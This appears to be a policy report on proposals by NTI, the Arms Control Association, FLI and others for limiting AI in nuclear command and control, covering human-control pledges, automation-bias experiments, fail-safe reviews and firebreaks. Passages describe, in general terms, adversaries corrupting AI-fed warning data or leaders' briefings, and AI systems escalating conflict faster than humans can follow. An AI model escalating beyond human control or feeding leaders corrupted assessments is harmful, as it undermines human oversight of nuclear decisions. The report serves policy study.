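# Arms control organisations' proposals on AI in nuclear command, control and communications

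## AI in nuclear command systems and the pledge to keep a human in the loop

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn a state of nuclear attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to its nuclear forces. The American version comprises more than 200 separate systems by some estimates, many of them Cold War equipment that the Pentagon is now replacing. US commanders want the replacement to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort warning data, brief decision-makers and keep communications open. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep a human in control, in response to the worry that a machine might start a nuclear war. The usual phrase is "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it.

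Several non-governmental organisations consider that promise necessary but insufficient. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The Arms Control Association (ACA), an American membership body, publishes *Arms Control Today*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came to the subject through its campaigning on the risks of advanced AI. The European Leadership Network (ELN), based in London, brings together former ministers, officers and diplomats. Its publications include *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a series on the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, known as the P5. ELN takes no institutional positions, so its authors speak for themselves. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a research institute whose scholars have also made proposals.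 A grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation, paid for *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American NC3 that the Federation of American Scientists published.

### From sensor to launch order

Hays follows a hypothetical Russian first strike through the American system, which is the best documented. Infrared satellites first detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England then track objects approaching over the Arctic. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, that an alert requires detection by at least two independent kinds of sensor. This rule is meant to prevent a fault or stray reflection in one system from being mistaken for an attack. AI could help at this stage by better distinguishing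 launches from space debris or sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has already experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data.

Command centres then merge the separate detections into one picture, a step called data fusion. AI could do this faster and with many more sources, including cheap satellites not certified for nuclear use. Hays asks how much weight such data should carry relative to data from certified systems, but has no settled answer. AI could also weaken the two-sensor rule, which protects against error only while the two sensors fail independently. If a single model processed both streams, one flaw in it could corrupt both at once.

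If the warning appears credible, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines, first to assess the threat, then to coordinate a response and finally to transmit orders. They may have 15 to 30 minutes for all of this if the missile is intercontinental, but only a few if it comes from a submarine offshore. In 1979, when a training tape caused screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) to show a false attack, officers went no further than the first conference. Decision-support software already calculates where and when each missile will land during these conferences. A more capable system could simulate the adversary's reactions and recommend courses of action.

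Only the US president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. He then chooses from prepared options or from a plan that Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, has adapted to the crisis. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to generate and re-rank such options continuously as new intelligence arrives. The president would still make the choice, but AI would have helped prepare the options.

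Officers turn the decision into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater to reach submarines. AI could detect jamming and reroute traffic around it. The crews who receive the message check the codes, two people must act together, and electronic locks on most of the weapons prevent arming without the right code. Hays points out that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process, which fits badly with software built for speed.

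Many of these systems also serve conventional forces. The military's most protected communications satellites, for example, carry nuclear orders but mostly handle ordinary traffic. Because of this sharing, which specialists call entanglement, AI can reach nuclear operations without anyone deciding to put it there, perhaps through an upgrade to a conventional data network.

### What is in use, and what is secret

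Missile warning has been partly automated since at least the 1960s, when early-warning radars filtered their own returns. Satellites of the 1970s recognised missile plumes automatically. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), today's warning systems still rely on rule-based software, which applies fixed criteria to sensor data and passes the result to human operators for validation. Planners have favoured such software because they can inspect its reasoning and the same input always produces the same output. The clearest public example of newer technology is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that press reports described in 2021. It merges data that NORAD previously kept in separate systems, drawn from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors.

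Most of the remaining public evidence comes from statements by commanders. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In March 2026 the command called AI "integral" to its mission. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said that August that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising its nuclear forces and NC3, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. The military is clearly moving towards greater use of AI, but it is unclear which models run at which point in the chain.

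Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That seems weak evidence about NC3, since those agreements concern research and model evaluation rather than the operation of warning centres. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of the system is classified and that they infer where AI is probably used from contractors' brochures and official hints. Even the Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 equipment are secret. Hays, writing in January 2026, found no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

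Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed official and technical sources for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She found that the United States was by far the most open, China was a distant second, and India was reluctant to discuss nuclear applications at all. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control mentions capabilities in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but most of what outsiders know about Chinese NC3 comes from secondary sources.

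### The wording of the pledges

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement about human control. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. The statements look similar on first reading but differ considerably.

| Statement | Operative words | Covers information that feeds the decision? |
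|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Yes |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US Congress, section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
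| Pakistan, 2025 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| US, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (unofficial translation) | Unclear |

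Suppose a model at a warning centre scores every infrared detection, discards those it rates as sunlight and merges several faint tracks into one attack with a high confidence score. The president decides based on this result, and nobody looks at the raw data. This arrangement would satisfy the Biden–Xi formula, because a human made the decision. The 2022 formula would also require a human to control the filtering, since it informs the decision.

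Even the stronger text has a gap, because each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". The American wording of May 2026 drops that qualifier. One could read this as extending the pledge to everything that informs the president, or as loosening it so that having an officer read out a machine's summary would be enough.

Section 1638, part of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, is the only one of these texts that is law. In it, the U.S. Congress (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities. Congress also welcomes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks, and requires human action only when the president's decision is carried out. The section creates no reporting duty or penalty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement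 by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, likewise presents it as permitting AI in early warning while reserving the decision to use nuclear weapons for people.

The other differences are partly political. China's 2025 phrase does not mention nuclear weapons, and Saalman notes that it returns to language Beijing used at the United Nations in 2021, before the more specific statement with Biden. Russia has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them, while Pakistan uses that term. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France support the 2024 "Blueprint for Action", which came out of a summit on military AI in South Korea and repeats the "informing and executing" language. China and India have not endorsed it.

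There is no shared definition of keeping a human in the loop. The UN General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command in resolution 80/23, but the nuclear-armed states have not agreed how to put the principle into practice or enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*.

### Why the organisations call the pledge insufficient

The organisations disagree about remedies, which range from firebreaks (barriers between an AI output and a launch) to fail-safe reviews (a state's examination of its own safeguards), but they largely agree on the problem. A person may have formal authority over a launch but little real control, because software has already selected what they see, the process has become too fast for reflection, or they trust the machine more than its record warrants.

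Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that keeping a human at the end of the chain does not fix the problems with AI in nuclear command systems. Current models can produce false information that sounds certain, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and attackers can tamper with them. An error may pass through several connected systems before anyone notices. Other states also have no simple way to verify that a human is in the loop.

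Their alternative borrows from the regulation of nuclear power stations, where engineers estimate the probability of each chain of failures that could end in an accident. States would agree on a ceiling for the risk of accidental launch, for example one in ten million per year, and test each configuration of AI and older equipment against it. For a false warning that begins with an AI error, the yearly risk is roughly

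*frequency of the error × chance that backup systems miss it × chance that people then miss it too.*

Hypothetical figures show why the last term matters. If the error occurs once in ten years, the backups miss one case in a thousand and people miss one in a hundred of those, the annual risk is one in a million. If operators have learned to trust the system and miss one in four, the risk rises to one in 40,000. The human check therefore depends on operators being willing to doubt the system. Saltini and Pan concede that the technique does not account well for human and organisational factors, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence.

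There are also serious arguments for using AI in these systems. Hays argues that AI could make warning data clearer, giving leaders more time and letting more people join the deliberation. Saalman cites Chinese scholars who expect better reconnaissance and early warning to reduce misjudgement between states that distrust each other. Distrusting machines can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a hostile aircraft. Hays cites the disaster as a warning about automated speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it under stress. The two readings are compatible if time pressure caused the crew's misjudgement, but they lead to different system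 designs.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Psychologists call excessive trust in automation "automation bias" and the rejection of good automated advice "algorithm aversion". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test in a national security setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers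 randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure understates how often they yielded to disagreement, because they had no reason to switch when the advice matched their first answer. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds, and participants could have switched in close to 46% of those. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, since switching to a correct answer is sensible.

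The paper takes its title from its finding about knowledge of AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the familiar overconfidence of people who know a little. The differences are real but small, and the estimate for the most knowledgeable group rests on little data, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

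The paper on the original 2022 survey defended its use of ordinary citizens partly on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that nothing suggested they would behave differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched less often, but the summary tables in Kahn and colleagues' paper put the rates at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The discrepancy is unexplained, but in both sets of figures the cadets' rate was roughly 60% of the public's.

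The cadets responded to evidence of reliability, switching in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been well tested and in 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Neither factor significantly affected the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education, which at West Point includes teaching about AI, produces better-calibrated trust, though they say they cannot prove the cause.

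A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that the civilians were worse at identifying the aircraft. In the practice rounds they identified 52% correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the earlier study had found that those who did well in practice switched less. The two groups also answered three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and the other after.

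The results apply only partly to nuclear warning crews. They weaken the idea that anyone in front of a screen will defer to it, and they suggest that training helps. But the cadets were about 22 and not yet serving officers, and ten quick rounds in a survey do not reproduce years of watching a system that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more errors of over-trust when automation was consistently accurate than when its quality varied. Trained crews have made such errors with live weapons. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

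The experiments are even weaker evidence about how a president would respond. Every participant saw the aircraft and formed a view before receiving any advice, so the adviser had an independent judgement to overturn. A leader in a missile attack conference has no independent judgement of this kind, because everything he knows about the attack has already come through the system.

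## The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposals on reliable warning and fail-safe reviews

In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper published by NTI, Hruby and Miller (2021) sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear command by risk. They judged decision support and keeping communications open under attack to be relatively safe and probably stabilising. They saw both benefits and risks in early warning. AI that merged data from existing satellites and radars could give leaders more time, but AI attached to large new sensor networks might also find the mobile missiles that China and North Korea rely on to survive a first strike. Those states might respond by building more missiles or planning to launch sooner. Hruby and Miller ranked automated retaliation as the most dangerous use in NC3 and wanted a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the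 technology was proven.

They also noted that at least one senior commander had wanted less human control over warning than the later pledges suggest. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that missile detection should have a human "on the loop", supervising the machine, rather than one in the loop, because of the need for speed.

Their favourable view of decision support has held up less well than the rest. NTI's next study of the subject, four years later, treats the leader's briefing as a target.

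### Attacks on what a leader knows

In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked how an adversary could use commercial technology against the people who run a nuclear arsenal, setting aside the question of machines taking control of weapons. They interviewed 32 specialists and identified three groups of risks: new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new routes to nuclear use, and easier proliferation and terrorism. They also identified three groups of opportunities, in warning, deterrence and arms control.

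The interviewees included a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and Hruby, who had by then served as under secretary for nuclear security at the US Department of Energy. NTI's co-chair and vice chair were also interviewed, as was Ray Rothrock, a venture investor who helped pay for the study. The study is not a consensus document, and Shaw and colleagues attribute most views to "one interviewee" or "several" without giving numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether a claim is common among specialists or one person's idea.

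Several interviewees worried about what the study calls "decision vulnerabilities", ways to corrupt the information a leader relies on so that the result is "good decisions based on bad information". An adversary might feed false data into sensors or the models that process sensor data, hack the organisations that support the president, or circulate a deepfake of a trusted adviser. The aim could be to fake an attack, to make the president doubt a real warning, or to make the president doubt that US forces are ready and loyal enough to respond.

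In one interviewee's example, which involves no adversary, a language model produces a detailed, polished briefing in seconds, and a president reading it may assume that experienced staff have weighed everything in it. The president may not know that a machine wrote the briefing, whereas in the usual tests of automation bias, such as the aircraft-identification experiments, participants knew whether their adviser was a machine.

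The pledges to keep a human in the loop do little to address these risks. One interviewee said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." A government can promise to control the AI in its own command system, but a deepfake is made with someone else's AI and may reach the leader through an ordinary phone.

The study provides limited evidence for the danger and cites no case in which such a deception brought a leader close to nuclear use. Official warnings travel over secure lines and rely on two kinds of sensor, so a forged video alone could hardly simulate a missile attack. It seems more likely to matter in the days before an alarm, by shaping what a leader expects and therefore how he interprets an ambiguous signal.

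Shaw and colleagues extend the same reasoning to missile crews, commanders and technicians. In their main example, a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023 after the soldiers' phones, according to Moscow, had revealed their position. They suggest that an adversary could go further and use commercial data to distract or manipulate nuclear personnel in large numbers. They cite a 2015 study in which a computer model judged people's personalities better than their spouses did, after observing a few hundred actions on social media. Predicting someone's personality, though, is very different from steering a launch officer's conduct. As a defence, one interviewee, the physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, proposed planting fictitious officers in commercial databases, so that an approach to one of them would reveal a campaign against real officers.

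### Better warning, and the data it would need

The same interviewees frequently said that AI could make warning more reliable, as Hays also argues. If so, keeping AI out of early warning would mean giving up that gain in reliability.

Training a model to recognise a large nuclear attack is difficult because models learn from examples, and nobody has ever launched such an attack. Developers would therefore need synthetic data, which software generates to stand in for records of real events. Hruby and Miller had found the same problem with hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and have made few test flights. Engineers could simulate trajectories from design information and models of flight, but Hruby and Miller considered this "no substitute" for large amounts of real data.

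A model trained on simulated attacks learns its builders' assumptions about what an attack looks like. If the builders expect a salvo from known silos, the model may handle that well but misread a smaller or stranger attack. Testing the model on cases from the same simulation does not solve the problem, because a high score shows only that the model's output matches the simulation. The study does not discuss why missed attacks are harder to measure than false alarms. Satellites record plenty of harmless launches and reflections, so engineers can measure how often a model raises a false alarm under ordinary conditions, but they can only estimate how often it would miss a real attack.

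Hruby and Miller warned that operators might struggle to spot an AI error, or to reach an independent result, in the time available. One of the 2025 interviewees urged great care in developing and validating synthetic data. Shaw and colleagues suggest starting with common standards, which might later give rival states something to negotiate about. That seems sensible, although a state that published exactly how it simulates an attack would also help an enemy design one that looks different.

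Their other safeguard is a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models assess the same data and vote. The study gives the idea two sentences and no figures. Some invented numbers show what it could achieve. Suppose three models each raise a false alarm in 1% of cases, and the system sounds an alarm when at least two agree. If the models err independently, the chance of a false alarm is

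*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.*

That is more than thirty times better than one model alone. But if half of each model's errors came from a shared cause, such as a flaw in the training data, all three would be wrong together in 0.5% of cases. The vote would be unanimous and wrong each time, so the false alarm rate would be about 0.5% and most of the benefit would be lost. If the system assessed 1,000 events a year, independent models would produce about one false alarm every three years, and the partly dependent ones about five a year.

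Requiring unanimity does not help much. The last column of this table uses another invented assumption, that each model independently misses 1% of real attacks.

| Rule for sounding an alarm | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, half of errors shared | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three agree | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| All three agree | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 3% |

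Requiring three votes instead of two makes a missed attack about a hundred times more likely, yet barely reduces the errors the models share. Reducing those errors depends on how different the models are, and secrecy makes it harder to build different ones. Real missile signatures are classified, so competing suppliers would probably have to train on the same government data, supplemented with the same simulations. All the models would also use data from the same satellites. Shaw and colleagues specify "distinct" models but propose no way to test whether they are distinct enough.

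### The case for moving faster

The study makes two recommendations, both to the United States. One is that Congress should set up a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation to report on technology, diplomacy and partnerships with industry, with particular attention to the vulnerability of people and networks. It would be modelled on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in March 2021 urged the US government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Shaw and colleagues credit that commission with the human-in-the-loop commitment in the 2022 review of US nuclear policy, which gives them some reason to think a similar commission would work.

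Shaw and colleagues also want new ways to bring private firms into nuclear security. They suggest a counterpart to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, and an "accelerator" modelled on the Space Development Agency, whose motto, "Always Faster", they quote approvingly. The United States expects to spend between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion on nuclear modernisation over the coming decades, and they make these proposals because they think too much of that money will go on replacing Cold War designs like for like.

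This is in tension with the rest of the study, whose list of AI's failings includes fabricated information, behaviour that departs from what users want, loss of human skill, and breakdowns too unpredictable for people to correct in time. Shaw and colleagues write that such failures "could be catastrophic" in a nuclear setting. Hruby and Miller had warned that adopting AI too quickly, without security standards, could increase the risk from cyberattack, and they wanted the military to learn from less dangerous applications first.

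This objection has less force outside launch and warning. The study's definition of "nuclear security" also includes detecting smuggled materials, verifying arms agreements and protecting personnel from manipulation. Speed is fairly harmless in most of that work, and a slow defence against deepfakes may be worse than an imperfect one. Speed is riskier in early warning, where an error could contribute to a nuclear launch. The recommendations do not distinguish early warning from the other work, and by Hruby and Miller's account, the Defense Innovation Unit has already worked with NORAD on Pathfinder, the tool that merges warning data. A commission could make the distinction if it reported before the accelerator started work.

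### Fail-safe reviews

NTI's other proposal, the fail-safe review, is older and does not depend on any view of AI's usefulness. In such a review, a state examines its own safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use, from the design of the weapons to the handling of false warnings. Reviewers with security clearances could ask questions that the multi-model rule leaves open, such as whether three supposedly separate models were trained on the same data set.

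The United States has conducted two fail-safe reviews. Senator Sam Nunn initiated the first, which a committee carried out from 1990 to 1992 under the direction of Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Nunn, who went on to co-found NTI, proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct its own review, according to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a history of the campaign published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts. Congress ordered the second US review in December 2021, in the defence act for fiscal 2022. It was an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems. It finished in 2024, and its findings are secret.

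From 2024, APLN and ELN, with NTI's support, held workshops to present the idea of fail-safe reviews to China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. Current and former Chinese officials attended a second meeting in Beijing in October 2025, and NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) records "strong interest" in promoting fail-safe among the P5. The participants agreed to work together towards a Chinese review, but there is no public sign that Beijing has ordered one.

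NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarises a meeting in London in October 2024 at which British officials opposed an independent review like the American one. They said that Britain has a single nuclear weapon system and that an in-house team already reviews it continuously. The United States also checks the British arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement. The officials conceded that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", but they feared duplication.

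In February 2026 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a network of former ministers, officers and diplomats, issued the campaign's most recent appeal, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, jointly with NTI, ELN, APLN and China's Grandview Institution. The signatories, 75 by APLN's count, include a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief. The only signatory with a listed Russian affiliation is an independent researcher, whereas the group's 2023 statement was signed by Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister. The request is also weaker than in 2023, when the group called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct reviews. The new text calls on them to strengthen their safeguards, a process that "could include" reviews. That wording would suit a government that thinks it already does enough, such as Britain's.

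### What secrecy costs

The signatories stress that these steps need no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". This is an advantage when the main nuclear powers have no arms control treaty in force between them. It is especially useful for AI, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot tell from the outside what software does, and its owner can change it quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also favours self-imposed limits, on the ground that international restrictions on AI would be hard to verify.

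Because the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they were thorough or whether anyone acted on them. Most recommendations of the 1990–92 review are still classified, and carrying them out took several years and two administrations. NTI's plans after the Beijing meeting included encouraging Washington to implement the findings of the second American review. The fullest public account of the British system is a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who had been responsible for its annual report. Gower was confident that the team identified every vulnerability, and explained that the details had to stay secret. British ministers cannot discuss the arrangements even in Parliament.

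How much secrecy matters depends on the review's purpose. If China found and repaired a fault that could cause a mistaken launch, Americans would be safer even if they never heard about it. But the United States could not relax its own forces in response to a repair it did not know about. A government could also announce a review purely for show. The London participants saw this risk and supported P5 talks on fail-safe only if no state used the subject for "misdirection".

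Britain's arrangement partly solves the problem, since a foreign government with access checks the work and nothing becomes public. But it relies on decades of shared nuclear secrets, which rivals do not have. Any state could take the more modest step of publishing who led a review, what it covered and what share of its recommendations the government had carried out. This would reveal no weakness, though other states would still have to take the figures on trust.

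### The statement requested from the P5

The February signatories' one immediate request was for a joint P5 statement supporting fail-safe, connected to the NPT Review Conference that opened in April 2026. The precedent was the P5 declaration of January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". British officials, whose government held the P5 chair from August 2025, had already told the London meeting that they were sceptical about acting through the P5.

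The five do not appear to have made the statement. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports a joint statement by only the United States, France and Britain, which encouraged talks among all five on strategic stability and risk reduction. China's representative had already said of an American proposal for such talks that China had "no interest in them". In June, a British ambassador listed his country's work at the conference for MPs and peers, including its leadership of the P5. The summary in *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (All-Party Parliamentary Forum on Global Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Arms Control, 2026) mentions no statement on fail-safe.

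According to InDepthNews, earlier drafts of the conference's text contained language on AI in nuclear command and control, which only Russia opposed. The final draft omitted it. Flatoff and Kimball say the five states did work together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

The organisers had allowed for a delay, agreeing at the Beijing meeting that a meaningful statement mattered more than meeting the conference date. They planned a third dialogue for about October 2026 and a possible workshop with participants from all five states in 2026 or 2027. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, said afterwards that the five shared a growing interest in reducing nuclear risks despite their disagreements. France is next in line to chair the P5.

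## The Arms Control Association's and Future of Life Institute's proposed limits on AI

The Arms Control Association names uses of AI that it wants governments to rule out, whereas a fail-safe review leaves each government to decide what to change. Its brief *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, set out an early version of these limits four days before Biden and Xi made their statement on human control.

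Klare and Liang thought it premature to rely on AI even to find patterns in early-warning data, and they shared Hruby and Miller's doubts about simulated training data. A model that had "overfitted" to thousands of simulated surprise attacks, learning quirks of the simulation, might mistake a conventional strike or a single demonstration explosion for the start of an all-out nuclear assault.

The Arms Control Association and the Future of Life Institute proposed a "firebreak" between warning systems and the systems that authorise nuclear use, with a person "translating" the output of one into the other. They also wanted the new NC3 equipment to do the same jobs as the old, with the same layers of human oversight and no "extraneous new software functions". Taken literally, this second proposal would exclude most of what Strategic Command now wants from AI.

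In September 2025 the association's journal published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan (2025) was more concerned with the systems around NC3 than with NC3 itself. A staff officer might use a language model to outline a problem, and the outline might influence an assessment that ends up in a nuclear briefing, with no record that a machine contributed. A firebreak between warning and launch would not prevent this. Shanahan also worried about AI agents, which act on their own across networks, because it is harder to enforce limits on them than to give them a task.

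Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wanted detailed studies of AI in both conventional and nuclear systems, and red teams to attack those systems to find faults. He did not want to halt adoption, and thought outright bans might be justified only where such studies showed the need. Disclosure would take little effort and would let a president know whether AI had helped write the briefing, but it would be hard to enforce once an AI summary had passed through several offices.

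Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director, gave the fullest list of measures at a conference of Nobel laureates near Rome. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) called for automated firebreaks that block any step towards nuclear use or escalation unless a human approves it. The firebreaks guard against software that acts by itself, whether through a fault or an intrusion. Physically disconnecting warning AI from launch authority has the same purpose, because a software error then cannot spread from one to the other.

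Kimball would also keep AI out of choosing targets for war plans and out of "adaptive nuclear targeting", the design of new strikes during a conflict. He fears that a president with minutes to act would receive a list of options devised by an algorithm. Under the proposal, nuclear-armed states would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI they use and its safeguards, which would give rivals less reason to assume the worst. They would also abandon postures that call for prompt retaliation, which are a large part of why leaders have so little time.

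In his September editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) added independent audits to check that militaries follow good practice. He asked only for "technical talks" on firebreaks, and mentioned neither physical separation nor the ban on AI in targeting. The omission may mean little, since an editorial has less room than a speech. But Kimball hoped that Trump and Xi would open talks at their summit that month, and he may have left out prohibitions because they are harder to ask for at a summit than talks.

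His longer-term aim is legislation and international agreements, because governments can change their policies at will. For example, a draft of the State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI called for human control of actions informing nuclear decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Klare and Liang's brief had mistakenly said that the declaration recommended keeping a human in the loop.

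### One false warning

Klare and Liang's overfitted model is a useful test of these measures. During a war, an enemy might fire a dozen conventional missiles at an American air base. Because the missiles are real, both satellites and radars would detect them, so the two-sensor rule would offer no protection. If the warning model then labelled the salvo, with high confidence, as the start of a nuclear attack, officers would convene a missile attack conference.

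| Measure | When it acts | Effect on this warning |
|---|---|---|
| No extraneous software in NC3 | Before deployment | Prevents it, because the model is not there |
| Independent audit | Before deployment | Catches the flaw if auditors test the model on conventional salvos |
| Regular reporting | Between crises | Probably none |
| Person between warning and launch systems | During the alarm | Stops it only if that person doubts the label |
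| No AI in targeting | During the conference | Leaves the warning intact, but AI adds no strike options of its own |
| End of prompt retaliation | During the conference | Lets leaders wait until the missiles land and prove to be conventional |
| Automated firebreak | At launch | None, if the president believes the warning and approves a strike |

The automated firebreak would guard against faulty software generating a launch order that nobody gave. It would act too late to stop a launch based on a false warning, because a president who believes the warning can give valid approval.

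The person between the two systems could do more than retype the model's label if they could also see the missiles' launch sites and trajectories. They might notice, for example, that all the missiles are heading for one airfield. The label's design matters too. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), Jon Wolfsthal contrasted a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Neither Kimball nor Klare and Liang specify what the person must be able to see.

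Ending prompt retaliation looks like the strongest protection once an alarm has begun, since it does not depend on anyone recognising the machine's error. It is also an old arms control goal that has little to do with AI, and it requires a state to be confident that its leaders and enough of its weapons would survive a real attack. Kimball and Shanahan both warn that AI able to track submarines and mobile launchers could erode that confidence. Kimball pairs this measure with a declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but the declaration would not help during a false alarm, because leaders who believed the warning would think they were responding to a real nuclear attack.

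### Would operators overrule the machine?

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2023 Future of Life Institute (FLI) brief by Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein (not the 2025 work of the same title), warned about AI in nuclear command, better tracking of hidden missiles, cyberattacks and disinformation. It also described "artificial escalation", in which rival states' AI systems react to each other's moves and intensify a conflict faster than people can follow. FLI had dramatised this in a short film in July 2023.

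Chaudhry and Klein wanted the United States to prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the highest-risk military decisions, with human control at each step rather than only the last. They asked for a law requiring "meaningful human control" over any potentially lethal use of conventional force, because the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Pentagon leaders can rewrite it. They also wanted the United States to renounce first strikes, expand its crisis hotlines, audit and stress-test military AI before buying it, and fund research on the risks. Outside the military, they called for a licensing regime for advanced AI. They called for statutes in the brief but did not endorse a particular bill.

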